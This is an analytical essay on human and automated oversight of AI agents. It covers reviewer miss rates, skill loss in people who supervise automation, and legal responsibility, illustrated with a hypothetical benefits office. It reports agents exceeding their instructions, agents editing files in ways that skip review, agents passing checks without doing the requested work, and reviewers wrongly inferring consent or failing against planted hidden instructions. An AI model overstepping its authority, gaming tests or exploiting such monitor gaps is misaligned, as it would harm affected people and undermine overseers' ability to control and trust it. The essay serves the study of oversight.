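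This design checks whether an agent has stayed within its instructions, but mostly doesn't check whether the agent has its facts right. Suppose the manager tells the benefits agent to suspend anyone whose income has risen above the limit, and the agent proposes to suspend the claimant with the back pay. The reviewer would see the instruction and a suspension that seems to follow it, but not the payslip, because the agent obtained that through an earlier action. The reviewer might well stop the agent from closing her file, which nobody had requested, but it would probably allow the mistaken suspension.

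### The error rates of March 2026

Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 actions from its employees' real work, on 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick check, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

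The slower check removes most of the false blocks, but it also lets through some harmful actions that the quick check had caught. Anthropic accepted that tradeoff because people stop using a reviewer that keeps interrupting them.

The 17 per cent miss rate is about nine cases out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9 to 30 per cent. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The test therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which software may be better or worse at catching.

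Even at a false block rate of 0.4 per cent, most blocks could be mistakes, because harmless actions vastly outnumber harmful ones. If one action in 1,000 were harmful, 10,000 actions would include ten harmful ones, of which the reviewer would stop about eight. It would also stop about 40 harmless actions, so five out of six blocks would be mistakes. These mistakes matter less than they would with a human reviewer, since the agent can usually try another route without disturbing anyone.

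### When an earlier remark passes for consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed changes to the main code), and the agent proposes a force-push, a command that can overwrite other people's saved work. The model identifies the force-push but treats the user's remark as permission for it. In other cases, it treats one earlier approval as covering a later action of the same kind. Anthropic tried rewriting the model's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

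Something similar could happen in the benefits office. In the morning, the caseworker lets the agent start recovery from a man who has admitted to an undeclared job. In the afternoon, the agent proposes recovery from the claimant with the back pay, and the software treats the morning's approval as evidence that the office agrees. The caseworker might also approve the second recovery by reflex, but he at least knows what he meant in the morning. The software has to infer this from a few words and a click. Asking him would remove the doubt, but it would add another prompt.

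### Fewer harmful sessions, but not by random assignment

Anthropic's safety systems flagged a number of real sessions in May and June 2026. Among these, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 2.4 per cent of sessions in auto mode and 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval. Anthropic reports that auto mode also had the lower rate at every other severity level it tested.

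Users chose their own mode, so this was not a randomised trial. The people who turned on auto mode may have had more experience or less dangerous work. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which announced the feature as a research preview, had recommended using it in isolated environments. Anyone who followed that advice would probably have done less damage even if the reviewer had blocked nothing.

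The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode. Suppose each mode had ten seriously harmful sessions out of 10,000, and the systems flagged all ten along with some harmless ones. If they flagged 160 sessions in manual mode and 420 in auto mode, the seriously harmful share of flagged sessions would be 6.3 per cent in manual mode and 2.4 per cent in auto mode, even though auto mode had prevented no harm. Anthropic does not publish the number flagged in each mode. The comparison could also understate the reviewer's effect, because an agent in auto mode can work for longer and so has more chances to do harm in each session. The result is encouraging, but it can't show how much of the difference the reviewer caused.

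### The 128 ambiguous requests

The 81 per cent miss rate comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers in Hong Kong and Zurich gave Claude Code 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. They varied how clearly each request was worded, how many things it could affect and how much was at stake. For example, "Cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" covered only the user's own jobs under that number, in the part of the system the user had named. There were similar-looking jobs alongside them that belonged to other people or other tickets.

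The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Another AI model compared each one with a fixed list of what the user had authorised. A human checker agreed with 44 of the 50 judgements the researchers sampled.

| | Unauthorised actions | Allowed | Miss rate | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions the model reviewed | 91 | 64 | 70.3% | 22 of 69 |
| File edits that skipped review | 51 | 51 | 100% | 0 of 42 |
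| All actions | 142 | 115 | 81.0% | 22 of 111 |

More than a third of the actions were edits to files inside the project folder, which auto mode lets through. In this test, some of those files held the records of jobs and stored data. When the agent couldn't find the usual command, it edited the record instead, though not to avoid the reviewer. Version control is a weak safeguard if an edit takes effect before anyone looks at it. The 100 per cent figure therefore reflects a gap in coverage, not how well the model judges.

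The 70.3 per cent figure is the fairer comparison with Anthropic's 17 per cent, since both describe decisions the model actually made. Ji and colleagues still warn against treating the two as measurements of the same thing. Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work and were alarming enough for somebody to notice, whereas Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side to test whether the model could tell them apart. A miss rate on borderline requests is a poor guide to how often auto mode fails in an average week, but it is some indication of what will happen when a user gives a vague instruction.

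Broad actions seemed to get more scrutiny than narrow ones. The miss rate was 94.4 per cent when the request named a single target and 77.6 per cent when it covered a loosely described range, although the mix of tasks explains part of the difference. This pattern would be bad for a benefits office, where a wrongful suspension usually looks like one small, precise action. Overall, the agent completed 32.8 per cent of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7 per cent with no checks, a difference of four tasks out of 128.

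The study used one agent model and ran each request once. No people reviewed the same actions, so the study can't show whether a person would have done better.

### From research preview to default

Anthropic has changed the reviewer since April. Its input now shows whether code is going to a public or a private place, and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Organisations can also list actions that it must never approve, even at a user's request. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic cases during a two-week pilot, and the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent after Anthropic made improvements. On a set of attacks that Apollo kept from Anthropic, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of the ones it had caught.

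Those changes address leaks and destructive commands more directly than they address an agent that picks the wrong job from a list. According to Anthropic's documentation, however, auto mode never automatically approves edits to certain protected files, which narrows the gap that Ji and colleagues found. Their 81 per cent figure may therefore no longer describe the product, but Anthropic did not report a new run of their 128 requests, or any other updated figure, in its August account.

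Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026, which Hall (2026) confirmed that day in *PSA*. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) reports that auto mode stayed optional at first for large organisations and for customers who use Claude through cloud providers. People who had set a different default kept it. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, wrote that he and his team had used only auto mode for months, according to Mint's *Anthropic turns Claude Code’s auto mode on by default*.

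On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same three plans. The company notes that its published safety data apply only to Claude Code, so the default has reached people who use Claude for other kinds of work ahead of published evidence about that work. Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that other people depend on.

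### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar feature, Auto-review, for its programming agent Codex in April 2026. Codex works inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can reach the network. To act outside those limits, it has to ask for approval, and a second Codex agent answers in place of the user.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the effect of automated review with 10,000 Codex actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and stopped and asked a person after the other three. Requiring manual approval instead would have interrupted people 720 times.

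| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What skips review | Reading, edits inside the project, narrow standing permissions | Anything the sandbox or its rules already allow |
| What the reviewer reads | The user's messages and the agent's actions | Those, plus the agent's visible messages and the results of its actions |
| When repeated refusals stop the agent | Three in a row, or 20 in a session | Three in a row, or 10 of the last 50 reviews |
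| Overreach missed in the company's own test | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |

The last row does not show that OpenAI's reviewer is better, because real and synthetic cases may differ in difficulty. What each reviewer reads matters more to the benefits office. OpenAI's reviewer can see the results of earlier actions and occasionally look things up itself, without changing anything. Such a reviewer could at least notice three months of back pay on a payslip the agent had opened. But it also has to read material that a stranger may have written, which Anthropic wanted to avoid.

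A user can also overrule a refusal, but only for that exact action and for one retry. The reviewer then checks the action again and may still refuse.

Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review approved 99.1 per cent of a sample of requests that users had approved, which shows that it rarely blocks requests that users would approve. The figure is weaker evidence of safety, because some of those users may have approved requests without reading them. OpenAI also warns that Auto-review does not guarantee security and should not be relied on to stop a model that is deliberately hiding its intentions.

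Anthropic paid another company, Trajectory Labs, to test both products with hidden instructions planted in what the agents read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09 per cent succeeded against Claude models with no reviewer, so the result mainly reflects those models' own resistance and is very weak evidence about auto mode. Against an OpenAI model, 19.03 per cent of attacks succeeded without Auto-review and 5.83 per cent succeeded with it, so the reviewer seems to have stopped about seven in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since released a new version.

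### Moving deliberation, or inferring consent

Supporters of automated review, like supporters of limits set in advance, want people to deliberate over rules and exceptions instead of prompts. The manager could write a rule such as "never start recovery while an appeal is open", and the caseworker would deal with the few actions the software blocked. Cat Wu of Anthropic makes a stronger claim. In a remark quoted on the weblog of Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, she said that for dangers such as data leaks, "the risks are far lower than the average human reviewer". Her comparison is with the average reviewer, though, and Anthropic conceded in its March account that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully.

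The argument is attractive because, on the OpenAI figures, a person answers three questions and has time to think about each. But those questions cover only the actions the software found doubtful. When the software reviewer wrongly infers consent, it allows the action without telling the person, so the mistakes that most need human judgement may be the least likely to get it. People could find some of these mistakes by reading a random sample of the approved actions, but only after the actions had taken effect.

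Software also has to interpret rules as the person who wrote them intended. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules that people had written in the instruction files Claude Code reads. Software classified only 16.6 per cent of them as rules that the product's built-in controls could enforce, and human labels suggested that the true share was lower. A fixed control can block a named file or website, but "never commit secrets" depends on what a file contains. Such rules need a reviewer that understands language, which is a good argument for using an AI model. But however carefully a manager words a rule, its effect then depends on how the model interprets it.

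Critics object to letting software infer a caseworker's approval at all. If software allows money to be recovered from a claimant because it predicts that the caseworker would approve, he still hasn't consented. People who think the claimant is owed a human decision would not accept even a perfect prediction. The objection is weaker for routine work, since managers regularly give human assistants loose instructions and expect them to fill in the rest.

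The other worry is whether one model can guard another when both come from the same developer, a question Pik (2026) raises in *Claude Code Auto Mode*, published by the security company Backslash. Hiding the agent's explanations from the reviewer keeps the agent from persuading it, but doesn't help if both models misread "clean up" in the same way. Anthropic's 52 cases already reflect some of this problem because a Claude agent really proposed those actions. The agent never chose the planted commands, so tests that use them don't reflect the problem and could make the reviewer look more independent than it is. Researchers could measure the problem by giving reviewer models from several developers the same set of agents' real mistakes and comparing what each one misses.

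### Evidence from outside programming

Harm may be harder for software to recognise in office work. WorkOS, a company that sells login and permission software, argues that the effect of a dangerous file command is clear from its text, which is often not true of a request to another company's system. In the benefits office, a command to erase a folder is obviously risky, but "set claim 48213 to status 3" could stop somebody's rent money even though nothing in its wording suggests harm.

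Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) provide some independent evidence in *Ajar*. They took 97 tasks in banking, travel, workplace messaging and office work, and generated actions that each task did not need. For example, when the task was to update a rent payment after reading the landlord's notice, the unnecessary actions included checking the account balance and sending money to a stranger. The researchers tested auto mode and four other systems on these actions, and weighted irreversible harm to other people 27 times as heavily as a needless look at the user's own data.

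By that measure, auto mode allowed 30 per cent of the unneeded actions, while the other systems allowed between 8 and 13 per cent in their main configurations. A plain list of permitted tools, with no check on how the agent used them, would have allowed 36 per cent. In three runs, auto mode refused 4 to 8 of 316 legitimate actions, while the other systems refused between 17 and 127 of them.

The 30 per cent figure includes needless but harmless actions, so it is not a miss rate for harm. The researchers also had to tell the agent to propose each action instead of waiting for it to do so. The agent did not always comply, so auto mode was tested on fewer actions than the systems it was compared with, and its reviewer was shown none of the steps that would normally have come before. When the researchers put the instruction in the user's own message, auto mode allowed every action they tried,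 which fits a design that treats the user's words as authority. An office should therefore not rely on the software to notice when a trainee asks for something that only a manager may authorise, unless somebody has written a rule against it.

A trial in a working office could come much closer to settling the dispute. An outside team would randomly assign a caseworker or an automated reviewer to each suspension the agent proposed. Experts would then check every suspension against its file before it took effect, so nobody would lose money because of the trial. If 2 per cent of the proposals are wrong, the caseworker catches half of the errors, and the software misses 17 per cent of them, as it did in programming, the team would need about 2,400 suspensions in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A caseworker who examined 40 a day would take 60 working days.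 At twelve minutes each, the expert checks on both groups would take 960 hours and cost about 48,000 euros.

The team should score wrong facts separately from exceeded authority, because a reviewer that never sees the payslip might do well on authority and badly on facts. Some questions about authority may have no agreed answer. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three volunteers judged whether the user had authorised each of 106 proposed changes in simulated office tasks. They reached a clear majority on only 78, and nearly a quarter of their ratings were "unsure". If the experts in the trial were just as divided over a suspension, it would be unfair to score the software against either "allow" or "block". The team could instead record whether the software stopped to ask a person.

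## Does long use of agents weaken or sharpen oversight?

Software that stops to ask a person helps only if the person can still answer. After a year of reviewing an agent's suspensions, a caseworker may be worse at deciding cases himself, but he may also know the agent's mistakes much better than he did at first. People who argue about the effects of long use often confuse three things that change at different speeds and can move in opposite directions.

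| | Attention within a session | Skill at the work itself | Knowledge of one agent's faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time it takes to change | Minutes or hours | Months or years | Weeks, if the reviewer hears how his decisions turned out |
| Likely effect of use | Falls | Falls without practice | Grows |
| In the benefits office | By four o'clock the caseworker is skimming | He no longer recognises back pay on a payslip | He knows that this agent misreads bonuses |
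| What can reverse the change | Rest | Practice | A new model behind the agent |

Anthropic's paid testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session, but that concerns attention and is no evidence about skill after a year.

### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about the skills of people who monitor chemical plants and other industrial processes, with some examples from cockpits.

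1. Designers automate the work they can specify. They leave the operator to watch the system and to take over when it fails.
2. Skills fade without use. People recall knowledge quickly only if they use it often, and they acquire it by acting and seeing what happens.
3. An experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may therefore have become an inexperienced one.
4. He takes over when something is already wrong, which demands more skill than normal running does.
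5. The most successful systems give him the least practice, so they may need the greatest investment in training.

She added that the operators of her day had learned by running plants by hand, and that their successors would not have that experience.

Much of this applies to the caseworker, who gets less practice at reading payslips when he only reviews an agent's decisions. The problem may be worse for his successors. *Agents That Teach* (2026) describes a controlled study in which developers who used AI scored 17 per cent lower on a later comprehension test than those who did the same tasks without it, and in which the gap was largest for those who delegated all the coding. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, quotes Anthropic's concern that junior engineers may not develop the skills they need to validate AI-written code.

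Other premises apply less well to agents. A chemical process keeps running while the operator works out what is wrong. Bainbridge noted that manual operators came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the state of the process. An approval prompt halts the agent, so the caseworker has time to reopen the file. He loses that advantage if the agent is set to act at 5 p.m. unless he objects.

Bainbridge also assumed that failures are rare. She recognised that operators who deal with alarms all day get plenty of practice. Today's agents still make many mistakes, so a caseworker who corrects ten suspensions a day may stay sharper than one who corrects ten a year.

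### Polish colonoscopies before and after AI

The most discussed evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres began using software that marks suspected growths on the screen, but only on some days. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without the software in the three months before it arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

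Before they began using the software, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, when working without it, they found at least one adenoma in 145 of 648 patients (22.4 per cent), a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

This was an observational study, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, performing 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, up from 795. The doctors may have hurried, and the researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent looking. The patients in the two periods also differed somewhat, although adjusting for age and sex left the result almost unchanged. Detection fell most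 at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, which can happen simply because an unusually good spell ends.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several of these objections. It adds that neither the average number of adenomas found per examination nor the detection rate for advanced adenomas fell significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The average did drop from 0.54 to 0.43, but the study was too small to rule out chance. The detection rate for advanced adenomas hardly changed.

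With the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, still below the 28.4 per cent found before it was introduced. This doesn't settle the matter, because the doctors may have become worse, with the software making up part of the loss, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find.

Even if the drop was real, disuse is an unlikely cause, because the doctors worked without the software in 47 per cent of the later examinations. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who are used to assistance become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. That would be more a problem of attention than of forgotten skill, and it could appear within weeks.

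### A Norwegian trial that found no lasting loss

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. The closest thing to a replication is a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had detection software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The trial measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

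| | Before | With software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last phases in either group. This weakens the case for lasting damage but doesn't refute the Polish result. For the experienced doctors, the statistical interval includes a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the Polish one. The software also never raised their detection rate, so they may have had little reason to rely on it.

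The timing also differed, because the Polish doctors still used the software on some days and worked without it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the software is gone. Staff at a benefits office that keeps its agent running would be in the same position as the Polish doctors.

### What experienced developers stop checking

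Software developers are the obvious people to study for the effects of supervising agents, since Anthropic reports that Claude Code users now average 20 hours a week with the tool. But the most useful controlled experiment of 2026 tested students in a single session.

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, asked 54 computer science students to program a variant of noughts and crosses. One group used an agent that edited the code directly, and the students could accept or reject its edits. The other group had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Students with the agent produced more accurate programs faster. They then scored more than 0.8 of a standard deviation lower on questions about their own code, which researchers conventionally call a large difference.

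Students who accepted edits automatically tended to understand less, though they may have been less interested to begin with. Stronger programmers understood their code better in both groups. That supports Bainbridge's premise that a supervisor needs the underlying skill, but a single session cannot show whether that skill declines over time.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, most with at least seven years of programming experience and most using agents daily. These developers did more than review finished work. They set limits before giving the agent a task, planned with it and watched it run. They also took two shortcuts:

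- **Treating the plan as the work.** A developer reads the agent's plan, finds it sensible and assumes that the agent followed it. This misses errors in carrying out a good plan, such as the guessed ticket price in the aquarium experiment.
- **Treating passed tests as proof.** The agent writes code, the tests pass, and the developer doesn't read the code. But *Building to the Test* (2026) warns that an agent with access to its checker while it works can pass without having built what the user asked for.

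Both habits could reflect good judgement. Someone who has watched an agent for months may know that its plans are reliable and its tests are adequate for a small change. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe the aim as efficient rather than perfect oversight. Mitchell and colleagues go too far in citing the same interviews as evidence that oversight degrades the overseer, because the interviews don't show whether the developers checked more carefully a year earlier, or how many errors their shortcuts let through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

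### More automatic approval, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), published before auto mode existed, gives the most encouraging figures. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions automatically approved every action in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns (stretches of work from when the agent starts until it stops), compared with 5 per cent among people with about ten sessions.

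Anthropic infers that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users check each action before it happens and seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run, watch it, and step in when it goes wrong. If this is right, they may be using what they have learned about the agent's faults to save their attention for when it is needed. A rise in automatic approval alone would then not show that they had stopped supervising.

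The figures fit explanations other than improved oversight just as well. Users who are asked to approve every action can stop the agent by refusing a prompt, but users who let it run automatically have to interrupt it. Suppose users interrupt 1 per cent of turns in sessions with manual approval and 21 per cent in automatic sessions, and both kinds of session have the same number of turns. Moving from 20 to 40 per cent automatic sessions would then raise the overall rate from 5 to 9 per cent, even if nobody got better at spotting problems. The real gap between the two kinds of session is probably smaller, so the shift to automatic sessions may explain only part of the rise.

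Users with 750 sessions may also differ from those with ten. The data cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. These users may have interrupted often from the start, in which case the average interruption rate would rise as casual users dropped out, even if no one's behavior changed.

Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. More agent errors would also lead to more interruptions. Suppose an agent goes wrong in 10 per cent of a newcomer's turns and she stops half of those, so she interrupts 5 per cent of all turns. An experienced user gives the agent harder work. It goes wrong in 20 per cent of her turns and she stops 45 per cent of those, so she interrupts 9 per cent of all turns. The experienced user interrupts nearly twice as often but catches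 a smaller share of the errors.

Many interruptions have little to do with errors. In Anthropic's classification, which a Claude model produced, 32 per cent were made to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17 per cent because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive. Even experienced users leave more than 90 per cent of the agent's work uninterrupted, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

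Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell instead, from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The count cannot measure supervision unless we also know how often the agent was wrong, because more interruptions may show better supervision in one group while fewer may be a good sign in the other.

### Practice, rotation and planted errors

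Bainbridge recommended that operators control the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator. The earlier suggestion that the caseworker work two days a month without the agent is the equivalent. This is a sensible precaution against forgetting, but it may not be enough, since the Polish doctors worked unaided nearly half the time.

How people use the software on ordinary days may matter more. *The enrichment paradox* (2026), a paper that models skill loss, cites an experiment in which students who used GPT-4 freely did 17 per cent worse in later exams without it. The decline disappeared when the AI gave hints instead of answers. The students were learning something new, whereas professionals would be keeping up a skill, but the result still favours asking the caseworker for his own decision before he sees the agent's. Bainbridge described a study that showed a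 drawback of having people check a computer's decisions. The operators made the decisions anyway, and the checking only added to their workload, so the whole system performed worse.

Rotation is meant to keep the caseworker attentive. Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people cannot stay attentive to a screen where little happens for more than about half an hour. That is a good reason to vary his day, but it doesn't show that after an hour on the telephone he would catch as many errors as he did before his attention faded. Moving him to a different agent every month could do harm, because he would have to learn a new set of faults each time.

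There is better support for using planted errors to measure oversight than to improve it. Planted errors show how many errors a reviewer misses, which interruption counts cannot. They might also provide the feedback that skill depends on, if the office tells the reviewer what he missed. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Some loss of trust might help a caseworker who trusts the agent too readily, but too much would make him refuse justified suspensions. The office should at least tell staff that it plants errors, and base them on mistakes the agent has really made. Otherwise caseworkers may learn to spot invented errors instead of the agent's real ones.

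### A year with the same caseworkers

Long-term studies exist, but they can rely on users' confidence, which is a poor measure of performance. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) followed AI users over three waves and inferred a loss of skill largely from how confident they felt about solving problems and checking answers. Self-reported checking was also a poor guide to performance in the experiment with compromised agents, where people who said they often checked AI output noticed no more attacks than the rest.

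A better study would randomly assign 120 experienced caseworkers to three groups for a year. One group would decide cases by hand, another would review the agent's proposals, and the third would review proposals but decide cases by hand one day a week. Researchers would keep testing people who stopped working with the agent early, so that the results did not depend on who stayed.

Each of the three things that long use can change needs its own test:

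- **Skill.** Every three months, each caseworker decides 40 files without the agent, ten of which contain a known error. At twelve minutes a file this takes eight hours, best spread over two mornings so that tiredness matters less.
- **Attention.** The researchers compare catch rates early and late in the day, as in the test of approval prompts proposed earlier.
- **Knowledge of the agent.** They plant some errors typical of this agent and some that it rarely makes. If experience teaches people its faults, they should improve mainly on the typical ones.

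With 40 people in each group, every round of the skill test would produce 400 decisions on wrong files per group. If one group caught 50 per cent of the errors and the other caught 40 per cent, the study would have roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. It would need more people if caseworkers varied widely.

Near the end of the year, the researchers would replace the model behind the agent for half of the reviewers. If those reviewers then missed more errors while their unaided scores did not change, much of what they had learned was specific to the old model. New recruits would need a separate, longer study, because a year is too short to show whether people who have never decided cases themselves can learn to judge an agent's decisions well.

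## Who is answerable for a delegated action?

People who ask who was responsible for a wrongful suspension may mean who caused it, who deserves blame, who has to pay, or who has to explain. The answers can differ. The agent caused the suspension of the claimant with the back pay, though her employer's misleading wage entry contributed. The caseworker may get the blame because he clicked "approve". The office owes the claimant the money, and perhaps only the developer can explain why the agent read the records as it did.

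### A gap where nobody had control

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that learning machines would cause harm for which nobody could fairly be held responsible. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. A machine's manual normally settles who has control, because it tells the operator what the machine will do. The operator is responsible for using the machine, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine doesn't behave as the manual describes.

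His example is a vehicle exploring Mars. In the simple version, a technician on Earth steers it by radio. The signal takes 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm blocks the view, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody would blame the technician, and society absorbs the loss. In the other version, the vehicle steers itself. It stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, records how hard each stretch was to cross, and uses this information to choose its route. If it drives into a hole, the operator can say that he gave no such command. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle was relying on experience it gathered on Mars.

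Matthias considered having an expert check a machine's decisions, using the example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available. He rejected the idea because nobody would need the program if an expert were available. The benefits office has a milder version of this problem, since it has one caseworker and would need five.

Matthias was mainly worried about machines that keep learning while in use. Many of today's agents don't retrain as they work, but his point about control still applies because nobody can list in advance what they will do when an employer's database is offline. His conclusion is too broad, though. He mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but somebody can be required to pay for an accident even when nobody is to blame. He himself notes that taxes and insurance spread the cost of such accidents.

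People usually reply that those who delegate should answer for the delegation. Although the mission's managers did not choose the hole, they decided to send a vehicle that would pick its own route, and they could have tested it or kept it off unfamiliar ground. This reasoning resembles the tracing condition for meaningful human control, which requires that an outcome be traceable to someone who understood the risk and accepted it.

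The reply works well for deciding who must pay and who must explain, but less well for deciding who is to blame. Suppose the benefits manager tested the agent on a year of old cases, capped its suspensions and gave every claimant two weeks' notice, and the agent still made a mistake no one had foreseen. She may have done nothing wrong, though her office still owes the claimant money. The reply also gives no way to divide responsibility among a developer, an office and a manager who each delegated something.

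### Blame finds the nearest person

Matthias expected that nobody could fairly be blamed, but Elish (2019) observed in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people often blame somebody anyway, usually the operator closest to the accident. She calls this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that here the operator takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation. The term also fits the Detroit investigators who were blamed for a false facial recognition match.

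Her first case is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off a flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. Then a relief valve jammed open and water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

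Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission found wider faults, but it too wrote that the accident would have been minor without "human failures". The plant's managers had known about the clogging for weeks but kept the reactor running. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but she objects that they took most of the blame even though designers and managers had at least as much control.

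Her account of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, bears more directly on approval prompts. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can count as having failed. A contract for a benefits agent could have the same effect. If it requires the agent to ask before suspending anyone's benefits, an agent that asks has met the contract, even if the screen hides the payslip.

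Elish studied press coverage and public perceptions, mostly in the United States, rather than legal liability. In her counterexample, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, and blame fell on the manufacturer. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and investigators had worked on the case for months before the public heard of it. An operator is more exposed to blame when an accident is sudden and public, and when he was visibly at the controls. An approval log exposes a caseworker in the same way, because it shows on the first day that he approved the action.

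### What the law does with a human agent

The law already has rules for people who act on someone else's behalf, such as an employee whose office tells them to buy laptops for up to 5,000 euros. Mondaq's *Agentic AI Part II* sets out the main rules from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law.

- **Within his authority.** He spends 4,000 euros, and the office has to pay. His authority can also be implied. If the office has let him buy cables for years without comment, he probably has authority to buy cables.
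- **Apparently within it.** He spends 8,000 euros with a supplier who has always dealt with him and has never heard of the limit. The office's own conduct made the supplier's belief reasonable, so the office has to pay, but it can then claim against the employee.
- **Beyond it.** He orders a boat. The office owes nothing unless it ratifies the purchase, for example by knowingly keeping the boat. The seller can pursue the employee, who implied that he had authority he lacked.

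Employers also usually pay for harm that their employees carelessly cause while doing their jobs, although no employer authorises carelessness.

These rules divide a loss between two parties who can both pay for it and learn from it. Software cannot agree to act for anyone, own money or appear in court. In *Mobley v. Workday*, an American discrimination case about software that screens job applicants, the court let claims proceed on the theory that Workday, the company that supplied the software, was the employers' agent.

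### Software as the principal's instrument

Courts therefore tend to treat software as something a person or company uses. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known example, though the software there only gave information. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's chatbot told him that passengers could claim a bereavement discount up to 90 days after the ticket was issued. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, ruled out claims after travel.

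Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, said this argument in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity", which it called "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and awarded Moffatt $650.88, the difference between the fares.

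Moffatt won because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to keep its chatbot accurate, so the decision does not make a company liable for every mistake its software makes. The airline also relied on contract terms that it never produced. Other courts don't have to follow the ruling, but a German court reached a similar result in June 2026. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, reports that the German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users could check for themselves. Neither court expected customers to catch the company's mistakes, but the rulings don't settle what to expect of an employee whose job is to catch them.

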